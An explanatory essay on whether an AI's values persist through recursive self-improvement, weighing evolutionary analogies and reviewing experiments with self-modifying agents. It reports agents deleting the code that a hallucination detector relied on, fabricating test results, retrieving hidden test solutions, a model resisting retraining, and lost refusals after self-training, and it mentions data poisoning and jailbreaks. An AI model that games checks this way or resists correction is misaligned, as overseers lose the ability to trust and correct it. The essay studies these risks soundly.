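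*The Response of Multiple Traits to Selection*, a LibreTexts textbook chapter, describes an experiment on flies whose eyes sit on long stalks. For ten generations, Wilkinson bred from the 10 males out of 50 with the longest stalks for their body size in some populations, and from the 10 with the shortest in others. By the end, the ratio of stalk to body length averaged 1.29 in males bred for long stalks and 1.14 in those bred for short ones. The females had also diverged, to 0.90 and 0.82, although he had chosen them at random.

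A trait can even move against the selection acting on it. Only 15 percent of the 634 medium ground finches that researchers measured in 1976 survived to the next year. Heavier birds with deeper bills survived more often, and among birds of the same weight and bill depth, those with slightly shorter bills did better. The next generation still had longer bills, because bill length has a genetic correlation of 0.95 with weight.

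Correlation can also protect a trait. *Genetically integrated traits and rugged adaptive landscapes in digital organisms* describes self-replicating computer programs that evolved under a reward for a single logical operation. Programs descended from two particular ancestors lost most of the unrewarded operations but never lost OR, and they often got better at OR as they got better at the rewarded operation. Critics who expect *r* to be positive expect selection for ability to preserve or improve values in the same way.

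When a trait declines, it is often hard to tell whether the drift is directed or random. Cooper (2014), in *The Origins of Specialization*, describes two ways an organism can lose an ability. Selection for one environment may reduce fitness in another, or mutations may degrade a trait the organism no longer uses. A decades-long experiment on populations of the bacterium *E. coli* grown on glucose has provided support for both explanations. As *The problem of mediocre generalists* recounts, Cooper and Lenski found that after 20,000 generations, populations with high mutation rates had lost no more of their ability to use other nutrients than the rest had, which pointed to tradeoffs. Leiby and Marx (2014), in *Metabolic Erosion Primarily Through Mutation Accumulation, and Not Tradeoffs, Drives Limited Evolution*, tested more nutrients after 50,000 generations and found larger losses in the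 populations that mutated fastest, which pointed to accumulated mutations.

Dairy farming has a similar dispute. For decades breeders selected mainly for milk, and cows became less fertile until selection indexes included fertility in 2003. According to *Identification of loci associated with conception rate in primiparous Holstein cows*, researchers still debate whether fertility fell because high milk yield works against it or because nobody selected for it. That study found genetic correlations between milk yield and fertility close to zero, while some earlier studies found unfavorable ones. In either case, selecting for fertility as well seems to have helped. Scandinavian breeders had long included it in their index, and *Genetic control of reproduction in dairy cows under grazing conditions* reports that measures of fertility stayed roughly constant in Norwegian Red cattle from 1985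 to 2005, while fertility fell worldwide.

The bacteria also show a weakness in the model. Random changes to something that works usually damage it, so the average *y* could be negative even if *r* is zero. Harris separates the two effects with the Price equation, which divides the change in a trait's average into a part due to the trait's covariance with reproductive success and a part due to the difference between parents and offspring. For an AI that writes its own changes, the second part need not be harmful, since the changes are deliberate. It could be positive if the version that proposes them cares about alignment and understands it.

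### When the correlation itself gives way

This problem is closely related to Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." For a self-improving agent, the measure is the ability score, and the goal is a system that does what its developers want. *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains four versions of the law that Manheim and Garrabrant distinguished. The simplest, regressional Goodhart, requires only that the measure be imperfectly correlated with the goal. A coach who picks basketball players by height gets tall players, but not the best ones.

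Eicher (2026) simulated this case in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*. Each belief in a population of models had a test score and a true value, drawn from normal distributions with an adjustable correlation, and models that scored well left more descendants. With a correlation of zero, scores still rose to about 0.4, but true value averaged −0.03 over 50 runs, with a standard deviation of 0.12. With a perfect correlation, true value rose to 0.4 as well. Stronger selection mainly made the populations settle faster and hardly changed where they ended up.

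In extremal Goodhart, optimization pushes a system out of the range where the correlation held. The model above can't show this because it keeps *r* fixed. *Self-Improving AI Agents through Self-Play* (2025) lets the equivalent of *r* decline as the agent updates itself, and decline faster when the updates are more aggressive. Suppose *r* starts at 0.2 and falls by 0.01 with each accepted step. Alignment then improves by about 1.7 units over the first 20 steps, but that gain is gone by the 41st. A developer who stopped checking after 20 steps would conclude that ability and alignment rise together.

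Assuming a bell curve may also understate the harm. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) treats a measure as the goal plus an error. Pushing the measure up does little harm if the errors follow a normal distribution, but if very large errors are much more common than very large values of the goal, the highest scores go with worse outcomes. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that the error is independent of the goal and still find an example of over-optimization when large errors are common. In repeated self-improvement, one accepted change could therefore do more damage than all the others together.

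### What researchers should see

Several predictions follow that researchers could check against a saved series of versions.

- If *r* is negative and *k* is small, many runs from the same starting agent will lose the same values. If *r* is zero, some runs will get better and others worse. A single run of 100 steps settles little, because a shift of −16 is only about 1.6 times the spread. The average of 20 runs would settle it.
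- Safeguards that cost the most performance will go first. Values that cost nothing will drift in no particular direction.
- Comparing each version with the one before it will miss most of the drift. *SAHOO* (2026), a proposed safeguard for self-improving models, measures every version against the original for this reason.
- Rare violations will appear long before typical behavior changes, as they do in the calculations by Brennan and colleagues.
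- If *k* is positive, drift will level off. Researchers could test this directly by damaging one of an agent's values on purpose and watching whether later versions restore it.

The model can also reproduce Soares's prediction that alignment scores improve before the failure, if alignment in tested situations correlates separately with ability. Answering test questions well is partly a skill, so that correlation might be +0.3 even if *r* is −0.2. After 100 steps, the test score would be up by about 24 and alignment in untested situations down by 16. Good test results are therefore consistent with both sides' views, and only behavior outside the tested range can distinguish between them. An AI's statements about its values are even weaker evidence. *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026) notes that an LLM can keep using the same words about values after its behavior has changed.

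If changes were accepted only for raising ability, and the AI's values still did not decline in untested situations over many steps, that would count against the defenders. A steady decline would count against the critics, but it would not show that Soares's explanation is right.

### Drift without any failure to generalize

The derivation requires only that the rule does not depend on *y*, so it applies even if values generalize perfectly. Suppose an agent always asks before destroying anything its owner cannot get back. Because nothing in the process selects for asking, the rule can accept an edit that removes the habit. The successor would then never ask, and its new disposition would generalize as perfectly as the old one did.

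Poor generalization, on the other hand, can occur without any edits, as when an agent that learned to ask about files erases a database. Researchers can distinguish it from drift by changing one thing at a time. If version 1 already erases the database without asking, its values did not generalize to that case. If version 1 asks and version 50 does not, on the same task with the same tools, something changed between the two versions. If version 50 has built a tool that version 1 never had, the comparison is fair only if researchers give version 1 that tool as well. Researchers can also run a chain that accepts proposals by coin flip. This removes directed drift, since the rule no longer favors changes that raise ability, but leaves random drift.

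Value drift under a rule that accepts changes only for raising ability is therefore weak evidence that abilities generalize further than values. Abilities might last longer simply because the rule selects for them.

### The mirror experiment

Researchers could check this by reversing the rule. They would start with the same agent and the same source of proposals, but accept a change only if the evidence suggests it improves alignment, regardless of its effect on ability. After 100 accepted steps, they would measure the agent's abilities on new tasks and compare them with how values changed in the ordinary run.

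If values decay only because nothing selects for them, abilities should decay in much the same way when nothing selects for abilities. If Soares is right that many different tasks pull a system toward the same good habits of thought, abilities should hold up or recover even when the rule doesn't select for them, unlike values in the ordinary run. A tradeoff between ability and alignment would affect both runs equally, because correlation is symmetric. With *r* at −0.2, selecting for alignment lowers ability by 0.16 standard deviations per step, and selecting for ability lowers alignment by the same amount. A difference between the runs would have to come from something else, such as a stronger correction for abilities or proposals that damage one more than the other.

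*SNP-based selection strategies reveal antagonistic and favorable genetic architectures between milk production* used a similar design, simulating 50 generations of cattle breeding under several selection rules. Selecting for milk alone still raised fertility, from 49 to 184 on the simulation's scale, while selecting for fertility alone raised it to 1,064. When selection favored gene variants that increase milk and reduce fertility, fertility fell from −153 to −412. An unselected trait can therefore rise or fall, depending on how it is related to the selected one.

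The two runs would be harder to match with AI agents. A test of values is usually noisier than a test of whether code works, so each step of the mirror run would select more weakly. Passing a test of values also takes some ability, so selecting for values could indirectly keep abilities up. And an agent that knows the rule for accepting changes will propose different changes under each rule, so researchers would have to draw the proposals for both runs from a common pool or hide the rule from the agent. Little existing work measures both abilities and values, even in the ordinary run. Pu and colleagues found that studies of systems that revise and reuse their own improvement procedures measure gains in capability more directly than they measure whether constraints survive.

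## Why do critics expect values to carry over at least as well?

Much of the criticism of Soares's claim concerns its main evidence, human evolution. Natural selection favored a genetic change only if it helped its carriers, or relatives who shared it, leave more descendants. Biologists call this measure of reproductive success inclusive genetic fitness. What the carriers wanted mattered only insofar as it affected this fitness.

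### What evolution did to human aims

Soares points out that our ape ancestors ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good. They couldn't have worked out how either activity would spread their genes. Humans can, but hardly anyone lives by such reasoning. People invented condoms, and they would fight anyone who tried to take away their enjoyment of food. Meanwhile, their abilities reached far beyond anything that selection had acted on, and they landed on the moon without generations of selection for skill at rocket engineering.

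Yudkowsky argues that human behavior still matched what evolution selected for when people took up farming, some 40,000 years into humanity's 50,000-year rise. He thinks it diverged later, when modern technology, including contraception, arrived too quickly for selection to respond. If he is right, repeated checks on human behavior could have been reassuring until just before it diverged.

In the evolution analogy, selection acted on reproductive success, the same aim that people supposedly failed to adopt, whereas the coding agent's benchmark leaves out part of what its developers intended. If the analogy holds, it suggests that a system can end up with the wrong aims even when selection rewards exactly the right result, which would support the explanation that values generalize poorly. It is weaker evidence about what happens to constraints that no test rewards.

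### Pope's explanation of the human case

Quintin Pope rejects the analogy in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). The essay won a $50,000 first prize in a contest held by the funder Open Philanthropy, according to Oregon State University's *The conscience of AI*.

Pope starts with the fact that each generation of animals performs billions of steps of learning, almost all of which is lost when the animals die. Only their genes pass to the next generation, slightly changed. Humans got around this bottleneck when they began to hand down knowledge through culture.

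A rough calculation shows how much difference that could make. If a brain updates itself twice a second and a generation lasts 20 years, one person's brain makes about 1.2 billion updates per generation, while the genes get one. Even if only one part in 10,000 of what people learn enters the shared culture, culture would still advance about 100,000 times faster than genetic evolution. The estimate assumes that a brain update and a generation of selection are equally informative, though Pope thinks the brain's update is probably the better of the two. The result is also proportional to the fraction retained, so at one part in ten million, culture would be only about 120 times faster.

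On this account, human brains improved smoothly, with no sudden jump in generality, and then their learning began to accumulate. AI developers can't make a comparable gain by saving learning that was previously wasted, because they already put most of their computing power into training one large model and keep the result. They train each new model from scratch, but each uses far more computation than the last. If every model used ten times as much as its predecessor, reusing the computation from all earlier models would add only about 11 percent to the newest model's total.

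To repeat what happened in human evolution, Pope argues, a developer would have to do three things:

- build an inner learning process whose own objective makes no mention of human values
- give it billions of times more optimization than the outer process that shapes it
- let it run without any supervision

Researchers have tried training with an inner and an outer loop, but not at a ratio close to that one. One well-known method used 10 to 40 times more computation on its inner loop than on its outer loop, and later work got about the same performance after removing almost all of the inner loop. Pope compares drawing lessons about AI from evolution to drawing lessons about cars from a company run by insane space clowns, whose cars explode because they use landmines as hubcaps. Other carmakers need not conclude from those explosions that cars in general tend to explode.

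Pope also denies that contraception shows trained values failing in a new environment. People learn their values from birth in whatever surroundings they have, so nobody alive today learned values on the ancient savanna and then moved to a city. Ancient and modern people are therefore two separate training runs on different data, so it is unsurprising that they want different things.

Readers have since asked whether reasoning models come closer to Pope's conditions, because they use very long chains of thought to work on hard problems. One answer is that training can use everything a model writes while solving a problem, whereas evolution cannot pass on an animal's experiences through its genes. The model also keeps what it has learned about human values from one problem to the next.

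Pope's explanation mainly concerns the speed of change. The coding agent already has something like culture, since each successor inherits its predecessor's notes and tools. If Pope is right, the agent's abilities should grow without the enormous jump that humans made. But its values could still drift without such a jump, because values can drift at any speed.

### What did evolution select for?

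In 2023, Kaj Sotala questioned the premise that evolution optimized humans for fitness, arguing that selection acts on particular traits and that fitness measures how strongly it acts on them.

Sotala gives the example of someone who breeds moths for pale wings, letting all of the pale moths breed, most of the intermediate ones, and half of the dark ones. With the numbers Sotala chooses, the gene for paleness multiplies 45-fold in a generation and the gene for darkness 32.5-fold. The pale gene is fitter, but it would be odd to say that the breeder was optimizing for fitness rather than for pale wings. In nature the favored trait can also change, as it did for England's peppered moths, which became darker when factories blackened the cities and paler again when the air cleared.

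On this view, selection favored the desires to have sex, have children and look after them, rather than a desire to spread one's genes, and most people still have all three desires. People also limited family size long before modern contraception. Foraging peoples had smaller families than farmers, partly through infanticide and neglect. Sotala therefore reads human history as weak evidence that values last. An AI trained throughout on one fixed standard should keep to it even better than humans kept to a shifting mixture of standards.

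Sotala's argument is reassuring only about the traits that selection favored. It implies that a coding agent whose edits survive by passing tests should stay good at passing tests. But selection never favored asking the owner before deleting a file, so the argument is no reason to expect that habit to last.

### Is the human case still evidence?

In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2023) imagines a history in which civilization developed steadily over millions of years and people consciously tried to maximize their genetic fitness. Mowshowitz argues that this history would surely have been evidence against a sharp left turn in AI, so the actual history must be at least weak evidence for one.

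Pope replies with the standard rule that an observation supports a hypothesis only if the hypothesis makes the observation more probable. He thinks the bottleneck made a sudden human takeoff almost certain, whether or not learning systems generally tend to take sharp left turns. Someone who gave such a tendency a 20 percent chance before considering the human takeoff should therefore still give it 20 percent afterward. If the takeoff had only an even chance of happening without the tendency, the same person should move to 33 percent. Pope considers Mowshowitz's alternative history nearly impossible, while Mowshowitz finds it easy to imagine, so they disagree about how well anyone understands the human case.

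Mowshowitz also objects that Pope's three conditions demand too much, because an inner process could escape control even if nobody created it deliberately and it lacked a billionfold advantage. Pope answers that the conditions describe only what it would take to repeat evolution's particular mechanism, and that AI could become misaligned in other ways.

Jan Kulveit, also in 2023, disputes the bottleneck itself. Animals pass information to their young in many ways besides genes, including teaching, imitation, hormones in the womb and altered surroundings such as beaver dams. About 10 percent of the neurons in two regions of the monkey cortex fire both when a monkey acts and when it watches another perform the same action. Kulveit takes this as a sign that monkeys already had a large capacity to learn by copying. If handing down learning had offered such an enormous advantage, evolution should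 have exploited it earlier.

Kulveit suggests that culture may have been the decisive event. On this view, ideas spreading from brain to brain formed a second evolutionary process, which led to fire, symbolic language and the division of labor. A greater capacity to learn from others could then have evolved in response. A new search process that starts by chance is more likely to produce sudden jumps than the gradual widening of an existing channel is. A commenter replied that the channels animals use to learn from one another are far weaker than speech and do not let each generation improve on what the last one learned. If so, much of Pope's account would still hold.

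Kulveit objects that nobody understands the rise of culture well enough to rule out a similar event in AI, though he does not claim that evolution predicts a sharp left turn. Pope's conclusion depends on having identified the mechanism behind that rise, so the objection weakens it, but does not fully restore Soares's analogy.

### A designer who leaves for 100,000 years

Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor model of AI training and proposes a different comparison. In his comparison, a fictional designer named Ev creates humans 100,000 years ago and wants each of them to pass on their genes about as well as possible. Ev corresponds to AI programmers, and a human's lifetime of learning corresponds to an AI's training.

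Ev makes people dislike pain so that they avoid injury, and like sweet food so that they eat well. She tests her design in the Africa of the time, adjusts it, and is satisfied with how people behave. She then leaves and comes back in 2025.

Many of the drives she installed still work, but their results would surprise her. People care about the position of Jupiter and the design of their tattoos. Some dislike the appetite she gave them and take drugs to suppress it. She gave people a taste for novelty so that they would explore their surroundings, but now they explore video games indoors. Byrnes thinks that as people gain technical power, their cultures tend to find more direct ways of triggering the drives, with less of the benefit each drive was meant to secure. If AI systems behave similarly, their values would drift in a particular direction.

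Critics such as Jacob Cannell and Katja Grace think Ev should be fairly pleased, because humans have not died out, most still want children at some point, and they may one day settle other planets. Byrnes replies that this depends on what Ev originally wanted. If future medicine replaced DNA with some other molecule, she might not mind, or she might consider it a catastrophe. In either case she would have designed the same humans and seen the same test results, so she could not have learned from the test which aim she had achieved.

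Developers have advantages that Ev lacked. They can inspect a model's internals and supervise it while it runs. They might also give it an explicit desire for what they want, whereas Ev had to rely on appetites that led people to the right behavior in the test environment. A commenter on Byrnes's essay adds that developers can specify their wishes in far more detail, because a language model learns from millions of personal stories, court judgments and works of philosophy, while Ev had only a few crude drives.

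The story is a closer analogy for a self-improving agent than biological evolution is, because people changed enormously while their basic design stayed the same. It fits worst where developers check each successor. Ev missed 100,000 years of chances to intervene, so her surprise doesn't show what would have happened if she had visited every month.

### Would alignment methods survive AI-driven research?

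Pope accepts that AI progress could still become very fast. AI systems might take over much of the research that improves AI, or they might seek out new training data that teach them useful abilities. He treats these routes separately because he expects the second to be more dangerous for values.

Pope lists eight alignment methods and eleven recent advances from capabilities research. The methods include reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers guide its training, and Constitutional AI, in which a model revises its answers according to written principles. The advances include a better balance between model size and training data, numerical formats that need less computing power, and RETRO, a design that lets a model look up text while it writes. Pope does not expect any of the 88 possible pairs to interfere catastrophically. Switching to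 RETRO might change which settings work best for training on human ratings, but ordinary engineering could find the new ones. Researchers made these advances without any special effort to keep alignment methods working, so a little effort should reduce the interference further.

Pope makes an exception for methods that depend on the details of a model's internal structure, since a new design may need new tools for inspecting it. He also calls for measurement, which anyone could do by choosing an alignment method and a capability advance at random, combining them, and checking whether the method works less well.

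So the claim is a prediction about 88 experiments that Pope had not run. Even if all 88 succeeded, the method could still fail over a long series of advances. If each pair independently had a 3 percent chance of failing, there would still be a 7 percent chance that none of the 88 would fail. A method that faced the same risk at each of 100 successive advances would have only a 5 percent chance of getting through them all without repair.

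Repair is central to Pope's argument. He pictures engineers who reapply an alignment method to each new design and adjust it until it works. In the model of repeated change, that work supplies the correction *k*, which is missing from a loop that accepts edits for their test scores. Pope's pairs bear on whether training on human ratings works on a new kind of model. That is a different question from whether an existing agent's values survive an edit, because nobody retrains them after the edit.

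Readers have also objected that the methods on the list need to push a model only a short way from its default behavior, and that the advances are fairly small. Harder problems, such as a model that resists having its goals changed, would call for stronger methods, which may break more easily. If many AI systems were inventing new designs and new ways of training, more of the system would change at once, and less of what a method was tuned to would remain. Mowshowitz also notes that all the successes come from models of roughly similar ability. He counts them as some evidence, since failures would have been bad news, but they don't test the range in which he expects the methods to break.

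Supporters of Pope's view answer that more capable models have so far been easier to work with, and that methods developed on weaker models have often worked better on stronger ones. Skeptics reply that this trend would reverse if a model began to deceive its developers, because a more capable model's deception would be harder to detect.

### The exception for training data

Pope considers it riskier for AI systems to keep refining their own training data, because a model's values come mostly from that data and much less from its architecture or the algorithm that adjusts its weights. Replacing that algorithm should hardly affect how nice a model is, but choosing different training texts could affect it a great deal. A model that chooses its own texts creates a feedback loop that might move its values away from those people can accept.

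He still thinks the risk is manageable. Training a model to act one way in one situation mainly makes it act similarly in similar situations, so the immediate effects are fairly predictable. Language models also learn from an enormous variety of internet text, and alignment methods would not work as well as they do if small portions of that text could easily ruin them. Indirect effects are less predictable, especially over many rounds of training new models on old models' outputs.

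One reader cited evidence against the reassurance about small portions of data. Attackers can plant a hidden trigger in a model by tampering with a small amount of its training data, and carefully worded requests can get around safety training. Both suggest that a small amount of text, in the training data or in a request, can defeat current methods.

The exception covers a large part of self-improvement. A coding agent refines its own data when it picks examples for its next round of training and keeps whichever selection raises its score. If that selection happens to favor examples in which an agent acts without asking permission, the next version will probably ask less often. Training makes the model do more of whatever the examples show, and this direct effect, which Pope finds reassuring, would then work against the developers.

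Pope also expects a natural limit, since an AI can learn only so much from old data and would need new experiments to master a new field. Byrnes disagrees because researchers differ greatly in how much they learn from the same measurements. In his own field, neuroscience, he often finds the data he needs in published papers that analyzed it badly. An AI could therefore move far from its starting point without gathering new data.

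### Millidge's case that judging is easier than doing

In 2024 Beren Millidge argued that alignment probably generalizes further than capability. His argument began with a suspicion, mentioned in passing in a paper on training language models, that a reward model, which scores answers, usually generalizes better than the model that writes them. Millidge gives five reasons to think this holds widely.

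1. Reward models are often small additions to a large model, sometimes a single layer, and developers get good results without putting much effort into them. Language models also judge whether situations are ethical about as well as people do.
2. Uncertainty is easier to handle when judging. A cautious judge can assume that anything unfamiliar is bad and lose little by it, while an agent that has to achieve something must explore in order to succeed.
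3. Checking an answer is often easier than finding one. In mathematics, for instance, verifying a proof generally takes far less work than discovering it.
4. Most human problems arise because people don't know what they want or can't bring it about. Few arise because people mistake a bad situation for a good one.
5. Young children know what they want, even in situations that are new to them, long before they are any good at getting it.

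All five rest on the idea that values are fairly simple to learn, because people talk about them constantly. Byrnes offers himself as an example of how judgment can run ahead of ability, since he has no idea how to make a super-plague but is firmly against making one. If people can pass on their preferences at all, they can pass on preferences about things that nobody can yet do.

Millidge cautions that a reward model may have blind spots, and that an agent optimizing directly against it can find them, especially if the agent is unrestrained and much more powerful than the reward model. He describes this gap as typical of current systems. Repeated self-improvement would widen it if the agent got better and the reward model stayed the same. Searching over many proposals also makes rare errors likely. If a judge wrongly approves one harmful edit in a thousand, and the agent proposes a thousand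 different harmful edits, the chance that at least one gets through is about 63 percent.

### Recognizing good outcomes and pursuing them

Millidge's reasons mostly concern an AI's ability to recognize what people value, which Soares's side already grants. A small scoring layer works well because the large model beneath it contains the relevant knowledge. One participant in the forum discussion *Alignment is not that hard* points out that the open question is whether the AI cares about what people value.

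The advice to treat unfamiliar things as bad helps only if an agent is disposed to be cautious and detects that its situation is unfamiliar. An agent whose goals concern only files would register no uncertainty when erasing a database. The comparison with proofs has a different weakness, since no standard like logic determines which outcomes are good.

The human examples are weaker evidence than they seem, because people who rarely misjudge situations by their own values may still not share anyone else's. A two-year-old may know exactly what she wants while her parents want something quite different. Similarly, an AI may judge situations well by its own values, but those values may differ from the ones its developers want it to have.

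Ramana Kumar's 2022 survey of the debate includes a more direct attempt to connect recognizing values with pursuing them. According to this argument, an AI needs a great deal of knowledge to be capable, but aligning it requires only a pointer to something it already knows. Training GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, cost millions of dollars, while directing it to summarize text cost only thousands. As models come to understand people better, the pointer should become no harder to install, and it should point to a better understanding.

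This is a better argument for critics than most of Millidge's, because it concerns what a model does. But it raises a problem for repeated self-improvement. If a few thousand dollars' worth of training can direct a model, a similar amount may redirect it, and an agent that selects its own training examples could do this by accident. Because the training is cheap, the original direction is easy to restore after each step, but someone has to do it.

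In the discussion of Kumar's list, one researcher gave another reply to Soares's side. The researcher argued that feedback doesn't have to be something a model could safely maximize, because its purpose is to strengthen some habits of thought and weaken others. If a model says it hates dogs and then denies having said so, penalizing the lie makes similar lies less likely. The model may learn to be honest where a person would lie, or it may learn something stranger. After more discussion, the same researcher agreed that developers couldn't solve alignment just by watching behavior and adjusting, without a theory to interpret what they saw.

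Kumar lists several other reasons for optimism. Perfect planning would take too much computation, so real systems may not divide neatly into abilities and a goal. Overseers can use AI to help with oversight, and they can examine a model's weights or test it in simulated situations. If progress is gradual, they can also try each method on a slightly weaker system first. But he also notes that companies have stronger commercial reasons to invest in capability than in alignment.

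If judging is easier than doing, as Millidge argues, developers can add a test of values to the acceptance rule with reasonable effort, and that test might remain useful in situations the agent has only just become able to reach. The argument gives much less reason to expect values to last when the rule measures only performance, because judgments about values then have no effect on what is accepted.

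### Have the critics changed their minds?

Millidge later put more weight on correction. In *Maintaining Alignment During RSI As A Feedback Control Problem* (February 2025), where RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, he still considers today's pretrained models an easy case for alignment. He thinks some existing models, such as Anthropic's Claude, may be aligned well enough to serve as a starting point. But continual learning and self-improvement could destabilize an agent that started out aligned. He calls getting its values exactly right at the beginning and then leaving it alone "almost certainly doomed," and says he agrees with the classic arguments on this. He expects success only if people keep measuring and correcting the system.

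This does not contradict the 2024 argument, since a corrector needs good judgment, but it does narrow the claim. Millidge no longer offers much support for the hope that values will last through a hundred unsupervised changes.

In *Do We Want Obedience or Alignment?* (August 2025), Millidge argues for giving AI systems their own values, set out in a public constitution, rather than training them to obey whoever is in charge. He was impressed that Claude, in experiments, resisted training that conflicted with its values, and he took this as a sign that those values were deep and generalized well. But he admits that an AI's moral code might generalize in unexpected or alien ways. As safeguards, he proposes that the AI refuse orders it objects to without actively fighting them, pause when unsure, and accept human vetoes. He assumes from the start that the AI is not scheming against people.

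The blogger S.K., who reposted the text with comments as *Beren's essay on obedience and alignment*, is less optimistic. S.K. argues that people need to be able to correct the wrong goals AI systems will probably pick up, and that a model that protects its good values from retraining might protect its bad ones too. In a chain of successors, resistance to change would preserve whatever values the system had when it began resisting.

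Pope does not appear to have revised his position in 2025 or 2026. In an undated forum reply, he repeats that evolution analogies are bad because machine learning differs from evolution in many specific ways that predictably lead to different results.

### Where the two sides differ

Both sides accept that capable AI systems will understand human values. They disagree about whether training instills a broad motive to be helpful, as critics expect, or something that resembles one only in familiar situations.

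They also picture different amounts of supervision. Pope imagines developers who apply their methods to each new system, and in 2025 Millidge said success requires continual correction. Byrnes's Ev corrects nothing for 100,000 years. Millidge and Soares both predict that a loop nobody corrects will fail. The remaining dispute is whether people can notice and repair errors as fast as the system changes.

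The size of each change matters for the same reason. If many AI systems worked on a redesign at once, they might change the agent, the training process and the tools for inspecting it all together, and engineers could no longer tell which part had failed.

Finally, critics treat the good behavior of present models as evidence about future ones. Byrnes argued in 2025 that such models could not settle the dispute, because people still did most of the work of selecting ideas and building on them. Systems that propose changes to themselves, keep some and build on the results are closer to the case he has in mind, so the behavior of their successors should be stronger evidence than that of an ordinary chatbot.

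## What has happened in AI systems that modify themselves?

Since 2025, researchers have built many agents that propose changes to themselves, keep some of the changes and build on the results. Most experiments run for three to a few hundred steps, and in most, the language model stays fixed while its harness changes. These chains of self-modification are short compared with the ones that worry Soares and Yudkowsky.

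### How do these systems decide which changes to keep?

SICA, a self-improving coding agent that Robeyns and colleagues released in 2025, comes close to accepting changes based on capability alone. Each new version is made by modifying the best-scoring version so far. A committee of three language models reviews every change before it takes effect, but SICA's instructions don't mention security. In experiments reported in *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (Roesner and Kohno, 2026), the committee objected to complicated or poorly tested changes but let insecure ones through.

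The Darwin Gödel Machine selects more loosely. Any version in its archive can become a parent, though the chance falls as it produces more working children. In the main run on SWE-bench, the best agent's ancestors included two versions that scored below their parents. A constraint that lowers performance could therefore survive somewhere in the archive. But people would use the top-scoring agent, whose ancestors are more likely to have dropped the constraint.

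In that system, the procedure that analyzes failures and chooses what to change next is handwritten and stays fixed. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) made this procedure editable too. Its program contains a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which rewrites both the task agent and itself. In the main experiments, the program could not change the tests or the rule for choosing parents. In a side experiment, it could rewrite the parent rule, which started as random choice, and it produced rules that combined scores with bonuses for neglected, recent or unusual versions. Average test performance was 0.49 with these rules, 0.43 with random choice and 0.53 with the researchers' own rule, but these differences were not statistically significant.

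Other designs change the scoring more than the underlying principle. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by the productivity of whole families of related agents, and Live-SWE-Agent rewrites its own tools while working on a task.

Agents that learn by keeping notes often have no acceptance test. They write down what happened on earlier tasks and retrieve the notes that look relevant to the next one. Some store failures as well as successes. Capability-only acceptance is stricter than many of these memory systems in that it at least requires a change to help.

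In an October 2026 survey, Pu and colleagues found that evaluations of systems that revise their own improvement procedure focus more on ability than on whether constraints survive and people can still intervene effectively. They also cite a survey by Chen and colleagues that found only limited evidence of repair across successive versions. Most of what researchers know about values therefore comes from simpler agents, whose method of improving never changes.

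### Abilities that carried over and scores that agents gamed

The abilities these systems gain generalize, at least to related work. The Darwin Gödel Machine more than doubled its success on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. Zhang and colleagues then took the harness it had evolved on SWE-bench and tested it with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model not used in the run. That model solved 19.0 percent of a set of SWE-bench tasks with the original harness and 59.5 percent with the evolved one. The same harness also scored 28.9 percent on Polyglot, which had not been used to evolve it. Transfer in the other direction was weaker. A harness evolved on Polyglot raised SWE-bench results only from 20.0 to 24.5 percent.

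Hyperagents transferred its gains to a less similar task. After improving at predicting which research papers a conference would accept and at designing rewards for training a simulated robot, its meta agents moved to grading answers to olympiad mathematics problems. Within 50 rounds, they produced graders that agreed with human experts 63 percent of the time, while the original meta agent typically failed to produce one that scored above zero. Part of that gap arose simply because the starting task agent could not put its answers in the required format. But moving only the improved meta agent gave almost the full benefit, while moving only the improved task agent gave little. The benefit came mainly from skill at making improvements, such as recording which earlier changes had helped.

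This system also repaired some of its own mistakes. At one point it accepted 99 percent of the papers it judged and was right only 49 percent of the time. A check it had written for lopsided predictions flagged the problem, and after the system fixed it, accuracy rose to 63 percent. Bushnaq's argument predicts repairs of this kind, because misjudging papers lowers a score that the agent can see.

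A score can also reward an agent for hiding a fault. With very long inputs, the model in the Darwin Gödel Machine sometimes made up results for tests it had never run. Zhang and colleagues had the system work on this problem for 150 rounds. The agent's code put special markers in its records whenever it really used a tool. Their detector checked for these markers in the model's own text, where they meant that the model was imitating a tool instead of using one.

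One version scored 1.67 out of 2 through genuine measures, such as deleting invented results from its output. Another reached a perfect 2 after only two changes because it had removed the code that wrote the markers the detector looked for, despite an instruction to leave the markers alone. These agents could not see the detector's code, and Zhang and colleagues found that this kind of cheating was more common when agents could see it.

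A rule that kept only the highest scorer would have selected the cheat over the honest repair, so this is a clear case of selection working against a constraint. It is not evidence of drift, because the cheating appeared almost at once and nobody tested whether the agent's descendants became more likely to cheat elsewhere.

Roesner and Kohno found another weakness while preparing their own experiments. The Hyperagents software gave agents programming exercises in folders whose stored history still contained the hidden tests and model solutions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes retrieved them. The code of the Darwin Gödel Machine had the same flaw, though the older models in the original experiments may never have exploited it. The Hyperagents team confirmed the problem. Using a stronger model may have been enough to turn a harmless oversight into an opportunity to cheat, without any self-modification.

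### What happens to refusals?

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) set out to measure misevolution, their term for harmful side effects of self-improvement. They studied agents that change their own model, memory, tools or workflow (the steps they follow to produce an answer).

To study changes to the model itself, researchers used Absolute-Zero, a method in which a language model invents programming problems, solves them and trains on the results. They ran it for 200 steps on two small models and tested each every ten steps on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. The share of safe responses gradually fell over the run, even when the problems the model wrote for itself contained nothing explicitly harmful. A short course of safety training afterward raised one such model's share of safe responses from 59.5 to about 62.8 percent, still below its original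 level.

One of the two models was a base model, a text predictor not yet trained to be an assistant, so its developers had given it few values to lose. The change in SEAgent, an agent that operates a computer, is more relevant to the dispute. Before training on tasks it chose for itself, SEAgent refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing sites. Afterward, it carried out such instructions and no longer recognized the risk.

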